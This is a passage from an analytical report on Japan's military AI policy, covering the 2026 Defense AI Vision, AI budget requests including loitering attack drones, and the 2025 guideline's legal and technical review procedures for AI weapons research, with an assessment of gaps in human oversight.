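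The Vision is more direct about bureaucratic obstacles than the 2024 policy. The ministry wants to end the habit of avoiding AI because nobody is sure whether it is allowed. It plans to bring in "forward-deployed engineers", who work alongside units and adapt software to their needs. Its first priority for data is still to inventory what it holds, a task it set itself in 2024, which suggests that progress was slow.

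The Vision contains no budget or deadlines. An implementation plan, still to be written, will set priority projects, each with a responsible person, a schedule and measures of success.

### From "human involvement" to "command and responsibility"

Kyodo judged in *Japan Defence Ministry’s new AI vision vows more use, stresses human role* (The Straits Times, 2026) that the ministry had strengthened its language on human oversight. The old policy required human involvement, while under the new one "humans bear ultimate command and responsibility".

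Under the Vision, people decide what an AI system is for and how far its authority extends, watch what it does, and intervene if necessary. They must compare its proposals with other information and their own expertise rather than accept them blindly, and the ministry promises training against automation bias.

But the ministry also wants to move from having people merely check what AI produces to having them supervise it according to the use and the risk. This could mean less human involvement in each decision. When an officer checks every output, nothing happens until the officer has read it, whereas an AI agent with delegated authority can take many steps in a row while the officer watches for problems. This is sensible for ordering spare parts, but may not be for a system that sends drones to follow suspected enemy ships and ranks the ships for attack.

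The ministry has partly anticipated the problem. It writes that AI in command and control should narrow down information and options so that commanders can decide faster, and that it is not aiming for a system in which AI makes the judgments. AI should also show, as far as possible, the assumptions, sources, confidence and limits behind a proposal. In intelligence work, people make the final assessment of an opponent's intentions. These safeguards are better than any in the 2024 policy, but they apply more clearly to headquarters than to drones in the field.

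The ministry plans to look for ways for drones to continue a mission when communications fail, but an operator cannot intervene in a drone that has lost its link. Human control then depends on what the drone does next, such as returning to base or going on to attack, and on what its commander allowed beforehand.

The word "ultimate" also leaves room for interpretation. A commander can be responsible for an attack that he had no realistic chance to stop. Responsibility gives him a reason to be careful, but does not ensure that he has the time or information to judge. 日本時事新聞 supports the general direction of the Vision and points out that only the implementation plan will show in which missions and at what stage people must supervise and intervene.

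### SHIELD and the AI budget

The largest planned program likely to raise these questions is SHIELD (Synchronized, Hybrid, Integrated and Enhanced Littoral Defense), a layered defense of Japan's coasts with unmanned systems. According to the ministry's March briefing, its draft budget for fiscal 2026 included 100.1 billion yen for unmanned systems, and it intends to establish SHIELD during fiscal 2027, which ends in March 2028.

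The budget request for fiscal 2027, *令和９年度概算要求の概要* (2026), puts AI first among nine priorities. In it, the ministry writes that it wants to make more use of unmanned systems than any other organization in the world. Total spending would be about 9 trillion yen, plus many items that have no price because their cost depends on the three security documents.

Most of the AI projects are among the unpriced items. The section on AI lists ten projects under the seven areas of the 2024 policy. Six have no figure at all, including AI for lookout cameras on ships, a satellite that processes data from other satellites in orbit, and the two main projects for command and control. The other four come to about 13 billion yen, though the ministry may add to two of them:

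| Project | Requested for fiscal 2027 |
|---|---|
| Unmanned aircraft to accompany Japan's next fighter | 9.7 billion yen, plus unpriced items |
| Services that forecast military and political developments | 3 billion yen |
| Forecasting demand for supplies | 300 million yen, plus unpriced items |
| AI for research and policy simulation at the ministry's research institute | 10 million yen |

The uncrewed aircraft planned to support the next fighter are meant to carry deception and electronic warfare equipment and to make their own judgments while working with crewed planes. The ministry does not explain how this fits with its rule that AI supports human judgment, although jamming a radar is very different from choosing whom to kill.

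Another item listed under unmanned systems comes closer to that. The ministry wants 36.3 billion yen, plus unpriced items, for three types of small attack drone that loiter in the air and quickly destroy people and vehicles. The request does not specify whether an operator would choose each target. If the drones chose targets themselves, they would resemble the munition discussed earlier, which Japan's pledge probably does not cover.

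For command and control, the ministry plans a decision-support system for the Joint Operations Command, the headquarters that directs all three services. The system would combine data, display the situation and help select targets. The ministry wants to buy existing foreign technology to get the system soon, while also strengthening Japanese technology. It does not give a date for putting domestic AI into the system. It also plans an "AI orchestrator", a platform that would choose among several AI models based on how difficult and how secret a task is. For highly classified data, it plans a cloud under Japanese control.

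These plans will test the Vision's promise to avoid excessive dependence on any one technology, product or supplier. Before signing a contract, the ministry intends to check whether it can take its data and specifications elsewhere when the contract ends. It does not insist on Japanese products, and it wants its systems to work with American ones. 小島 thinks independence would be hard to achieve because a few American companies dominate the market, and suspects that the ministry wants to use American models while keeping the ability to switch or stop. An orchestrator that runs several models would help preserve that ability, but a targeting system bought in a hurry could weaken it, since officers' training and the SDF's data would soon be tied to one company's product.

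Building a domestic alternative will take time. The 2026 defense white paper calls for closer partnerships with technology companies and startups, according to the American military newspaper Stars and Stripes (Robson and Kusumoto, 2026). As an example of the difficulty, Koizumi said in October that a Japanese drone startup depended so heavily on defense contracts that it struggled to borrow from Japanese banks and had to look for foreign venture capital. He announced that the ministry would reorganize its research around military functions instead of types of equipment such as ships and aircraft.

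### The defense-only principle and the pressure of time

Under its defense-only principle (*senshu bōei*), Japan uses force only after an attack on it and only to the minimum extent necessary. *视频丨日本将AI用于军事 日媒批其或违背“专守防卫”原则* (2026), a report by the Chinese state media outlet 千龙网, attributes to Japanese media the argument that military AI could lead to excessive force and so violate this principle. Chinese state media have an interest in presenting Japan as a threat, but the argument still deserves an answer.

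AI does not enlarge the force that Japan may lawfully use. A program that identifies landing craft off a Japanese island serves defense in the ordinary sense. The worry is more plausible where the same tools support strikes on another country's territory. The fiscal 2027 request describes long-range missiles and drones as means of counterattack, and the planned decision-support system would help select targets. Someone must then judge whether an attack on Japan has begun and how much force is enough to stop it. These judgments depend on an opponent's intentions and on politics, and they lack the kind of correct answer that the ministry required in 2024 as a condition for using AI.

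Koizumi answers in general terms that Japan practices deterrence by denial, meaning it will not attack on its own initiative but must be able to stop threats against it. The Vision adds that AI must comply with domestic law and that humans make the decisions. Humans are therefore responsible for keeping within the principle, but neither statement addresses how quickly they must decide. In the same October speech, Koizumi said that Japan must detect threats, decide and respond faster than its opponents. Comparing an AI proposal with other sources, as the Vision requires, takes time, and an officer under missile attack may have only a few minutes.

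Decisions can be faster without being careless if software does the sorting and leaves commanders more time to think about the choices that matter, as the ministry hopes. That depends on whether headquarters use the time saved for judgment or for handling more targets. The ministry plans to measure both the quality and the speed of decisions. Speed is much easier to measure, so the principle of human judgment will have little effect unless the implementation plan includes a convincing test of quality.

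## The 2025 guideline for AI in weapons research and development

In its 2024 policy, the ministry promised separate rules for weapons research, and Defense Minister Gen Nakatani announced them on 6 June 2025. According to the Ministry of Defense's *Press Conference by Defense Minister Nakatani* (2025), he said the rules were meant to manage risk across the ministry's research programs and to tell companies in advance what the ministry would require of them. He expected this advance notice to bring more AI into defense equipment.

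Japan's Ministry of Defense says the people who plan and run research projects "should comply with" the guideline, but it is not a law. It matters most to the Acquisition, Technology and Logistics Agency (ATLA), the part of the ministry that develops and buys equipment. Unlike the Political Declaration and the REAIM documents, the guideline contains a procedure that can stop a weapon's development.

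### Sorting projects by risk

The first step in the procedure is to determine whether the AI's output affects any function with destructive capability, such as aiming or firing a gun. If it does not, the project is low-risk, and the office running it does the assessment alone, going through a technical checklist at its ordinary progress meetings.

If the output does affect such a function, the project must pass a legal and policy review before it starts. The ministry cancels projects that fail. Those that pass count as high-risk and undergo technical reviews until development ends. The guideline does not specify who makes the initial classification. An office that classified its own project as low-risk would avoid both reviews.

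Press reports described a narrower test than the guideline's. The Asia Business Daily's *Japan Announces First 'AI Weapons Guidelines'... Restrictions on Development of Uncontrollable Weapons*, which drew on two Japanese newspapers, defined high-risk weapons as those in which AI can identify a target and attack it immediately, and low-risk weapons as those with human judgment in the attack process. Under those definitions, a gunsight that finds targets and aims the gun but leaves the trigger to a soldier would not be reviewed. The guideline's actual wording would require a review, because the AI affects where the gun points.

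The ministry decides whether equipment is "low-risk" by the concerns that states have raised about LAWS, so software that sends an ambulance down the wrong road is low-risk even if a patient dies as a result.

### The legal and policy review

A panel that includes legal experts and the ministry offices responsible for the subject examines the project while the weapon is still a concept. The panel applies Requirement A, which has two parts.

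A-1 is compliance with international and domestic law. The panel asks whether the concept includes measures against unnecessary suffering and excessive civilian harm, whether the weapon can be limited to attacking military targets, and whether its users can take precautions from choosing a target until the attack. The ministry acknowledges that none of this is specific to AI.

A-2, which comes from Japan's working paper of May 2024, excludes lethal weapons that operate completely without human involvement. The panel's checklist divides it into two questions. One repeats the pledge to exclude these weapons, and the other is whether the concept allows "an appropriate level of human judgment to intervene" and keeps the weapon within a responsible chain of human command.

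The question about judgment makes the review stricter than the pledge alone, because the project office must show where a person exercises judgment. The ministry therefore seems to use the stricter reading of the pledge internally, though the guideline does not define "appropriate".

### The technical review

A second panel, made up of ministry personnel who know AI technology, reviews high-risk prototypes before the project starts, before the design is approved, before testing and before operation begins. It consults outside experts when necessary. The panel checks that the prototype will still satisfy Requirement A in real use, and it applies the seven parts of Requirement B.

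| Requirement | What the panel checks |
|---|---|
| B-1 Human responsibility | Operators can intervene and control the system at the right time, and their duties are clear |
| B-2 Operator understanding | Operators can learn how the system behaves, avoid relying on it too much and get faults corrected |
| B-3 Fairness | The developers have looked for harmful bias in the data and model and reduced it to an acceptable level |
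| B-4 Verifiability and transparency | Records of data, methods and algorithms allow later checks, and a specific person is accountable |
| B-5 Reliability and validity | Tests use several measures and realistic data, and the system is secure and easy to maintain |
| B-6 Safety | Safety mechanisms reduce the risk of malfunctions and serious accidents |
| B-7 Law | Measures keep the system's operation within international law, domestic law and internal rules |

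The guideline requires cancellation only when a project fails the legal and policy review, and sets no penalty for failing a technical review. The timing suggests that the project office would have to correct a fault before moving to the next stage, but the ministry has not stated this explicitly.

### Two ground vehicles

The Ministry of Defense's *The Significance of Establishing Guidelines for Responsible AI Application* (2025), an English summary of the guideline, includes among its illustrations a system of unmanned ground vehicles planned for fiscal 2025 to 2027. The vehicles gather information, keep watch, carry supplies, transport patients and destroy enemy unmanned vehicles. ATLA could, for example, develop one vehicle for supplies and another for attack, both using machine learning.

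The supply vehicle has software that recognizes tracks and steers around obstacles. It is low-risk because it has no weapon. The project office checks it against Requirement B and might ask, for example, whether software trained on dry roads also works on snow. Nobody outside the office has to review the project. The guideline has no provision for canceling the project, so only the office's own findings or an ordinary management decision would stop it.

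The attack vehicle has software that recognizes enemy vehicles and aims a gun at them. Because the AI affects the gun, the legal and policy panel must review the concept before the project starts. Under A-1, the panel would ask whether the software could mistake a tractor for a target, what prevents the vehicle from firing near civilians, and whether the crew can call off an attack. If there were no good answers, the ministry would have to cancel the project.

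The result under A-2 depends on what the operator does. If the vehicle shows each target to an operator, who decides whether to fire, it should pass easily. It is much harder to judge if it patrols a stretch of coast and fires at whatever it classes as an enemy vehicle. The panel would have to decide whether choosing the area and the type of target is enough human judgment, and the guideline sets no threshold. ATLA might also argue that a weapon for destroying unmanned vehicles is not lethal, although its gun could kill anyone standing nearby. That argument would not settle the question about human judgment, which does not mention lethality.

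If the concept passed, the technical panel would take over. Before approving the design, it would check that the operator has time to intervene and that the vehicle responds safely if it loses its radio link. Before the trials, it would check the test plans. Before the vehicle entered operation, it would review how the software had performed against camouflage and decoys.

A reconnaissance vehicle from the same system is harder to classify, because it has no gun but might find the targets that the attack vehicle then destroys. The guideline's test concerns destructive functions "within the system in which the equipment is included", so the reconnaissance vehicle needs a review if all the vehicles form one system, but not if each is a separate system. The same uncertainty affects targeting software at a headquarters, which could influence far more attacks than one armed vehicle.

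### American principles and American tools

Requirement B draws on the AI principles of other armed forces. In 2020 the US Defense Department adopted the principles that AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Japan's requirements on fairness, verifiability and reliability closely match three of them. The ministry also cites Britain and France, whose defense ministries oppose research and development of fully autonomous lethal weapons.

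An appendix suggests checking Requirement B with the US Defense Department's Responsible AI Toolkit. It lists 14 tools, most of them free and widely used in industry. One is a nine-question test of how much people trust a system. Another generates attacks on a model to see whether an enemy could fool it, and a third detects domain shift, the problem with unfamiliar data that the ministry raised in 2024. Project offices may consult the list but do not have to.

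Some of the tools are less useful for weapons than others. The fairness tools test whether a model treats people differently by race, gender or age, which matters for recruitment software but has little to do with telling a tank from a truck. The appendix lists no tool for B-1, on human responsibility, or B-7, on the law, and software probably cannot measure either. Reviewers must therefore rely on their own judgment for the decisions most relevant to autonomous weapons.

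### The dispute over independent review

The Japan Times identified two weaknesses when the guideline came out. Ministry officials screen the ministry's own projects, which makes objectivity hard to ensure. The reviews also depend on how much companies disclose about AI data they regard as intellectual property.

The guideline partly addresses the first criticism. It separates the two panels from the project office, puts legal experts on one, and allows the other to consult outsiders. But the ministry still makes the decision, and it is judging weapons that it wants. The legal experts need not come from outside the ministry, and the English summary depicts both panels as internal meetings. An outside AI expert appears only in the technical review, to give an opinion.

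The Pentagon also uses internal review, and secrecy limits who can see a weapon's design in any country. The ministry could still let outsiders with security clearance take part in decisions, or publish how many projects it has reviewed and rejected, but the guideline provides for neither.

Under B-4, reviewers can ask for records of the data and algorithms, and for someone accountable within the development team, which includes its contractors. But the guideline doesn't specify what a company must hand over, and the ministry has a reason not to demand too much. Hinata-Yamaguchi (2026), in *Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Defence Planning*, writes that the guideline is also meant to reassure and attract companies and universities, since many in Japan have long hesitated to work with the military. A firm that sells the same image recognition to civilian customers might give up a defense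 contract rather than reveal its training data.

The Defense AI Vision may help with this, because in a passage quoted by 小島, the ministry promises to keep the core skills for evaluating AI inside Japan. Reviewers with those skills could test a product themselves and rely less on the supplier's description.

### The public record since June 2025

The ministry called the guideline a "living document" that it would update, but as of early December 2026 it does not appear to have published a second version. Japan AI Safety Institute's *Factsheet of AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026), a government survey from March, lists the guideline among official AI guidelines without noting a revision. The ministry left the details of the review procedures to separate rules, which do not appear to be public. It has not publicly named a project that passed or failed a review, so outsiders cannot tell whether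 the reviews have ever stopped or changed a weapon.

ATLA used the guideline in an August 2026 call for proposals to study how AI could control the uncrewed aircraft that will accompany Japan's next fighter. It cites the guideline for the premise that an appropriate level of human judgment must be present and that the aircraft must operate within a responsible chain of human command. The study is to run until March 2029 and cost roughly 600 million yen.

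ATLA admits that this involvement is not always possible. A human may take an unpredictable amount of time to decide, and bad weather or jamming may delay or block the order. ATLA therefore wants software that can respond sensibly before the human decision arrives and explain its reasons to a pilot in ordinary language. Applicants must be able to develop software that assesses the situation and chooses actions autonomously in air combat with medium-range missiles.

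ATLA keeps human judgment as a premise, so it is not asking for an aircraft that fires missiles without a human decision. But it does not specify what the aircraft should do if that decision never arrives, although A-2 would treat flying home and attacking very differently. The call does not mention a legal and policy review, but the study may not need one yet because the guideline mainly concerns prototypes.

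### Weapons and projects outside the guideline

The guideline covers a weapon from its concept to the end of its development. It does not cover drones that the SDF buys ready-made, or how units use any weapon. In the ministry's budget request for fiscal 2027, for example, the guideline covers the development of a small general-purpose ground vehicle if the vehicle uses machine learning, but apparently not the acquisition of attack drones.

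Japan could well buy more unmanned systems than it develops itself. The draft buildup program includes more than 50,000 of them, among them about 10,000 long-range drones for attacking ground targets and 1,200 ground vehicles, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV. If most are bought as finished products, the reviews will affect only a small part of Japan's unmanned forces.

Legal checks still apply to purchases. The ministry states that it will not introduce equipment whose use is unlawful, and Japan is a party to Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which requires states to examine the legality of new weapons they develop or acquire. Both commitments correspond to A-1, and neither requires anyone to apply A-2 to a purchase. 日本時事新聞 reports that, under the Defense AI Vision, the ministry will ensure the lawful and responsible use of AI equipment according to "relevant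 rules". It is unclear whether these rules will include a test like A-2 for purchases.

The guideline also defines AI as machine learning, so a radar-hunting drone that matches signals against a list written by engineers needs no review, no matter how little its operator supervises it. Software that learns from data is harder to predict and explain than fixed rules. This difference supports limiting the technical requirements to machine learning much better than it supports limiting A-2, because whether a human exercises judgment over an attack does not depend on how engineers produced the software.

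The guideline has exceptions even within research and development. The Japanese original limits it "in principle" to projects that build prototypes. For projects already under way in June 2025, the ministry promised only to consider each case individually. Three of the four AI projects listed in the English summary began before then. One, a long-endurance underwater vehicle, was due to finish before the guideline existed. The other two are AI for unmanned aircraft, which runs to fiscal 2027, and an unmanned combat support vessel, which runs to fiscal 2030. The vessel has years of design and testing ahead, so technical reviews would still be useful, but the guideline does not guarantee them.

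The ministry describes A-2 as Japan's current policy and will consider revising it if international discussions produce new ideas that Japan thinks it should follow. If the GGE agreed on a stricter rule by 2028, Japan could adopt it for its own research without waiting for a treaty. It could also relax A-2 if its allies settled on a looser standard. The ministry has less freedom to change A-1, which rests on law.
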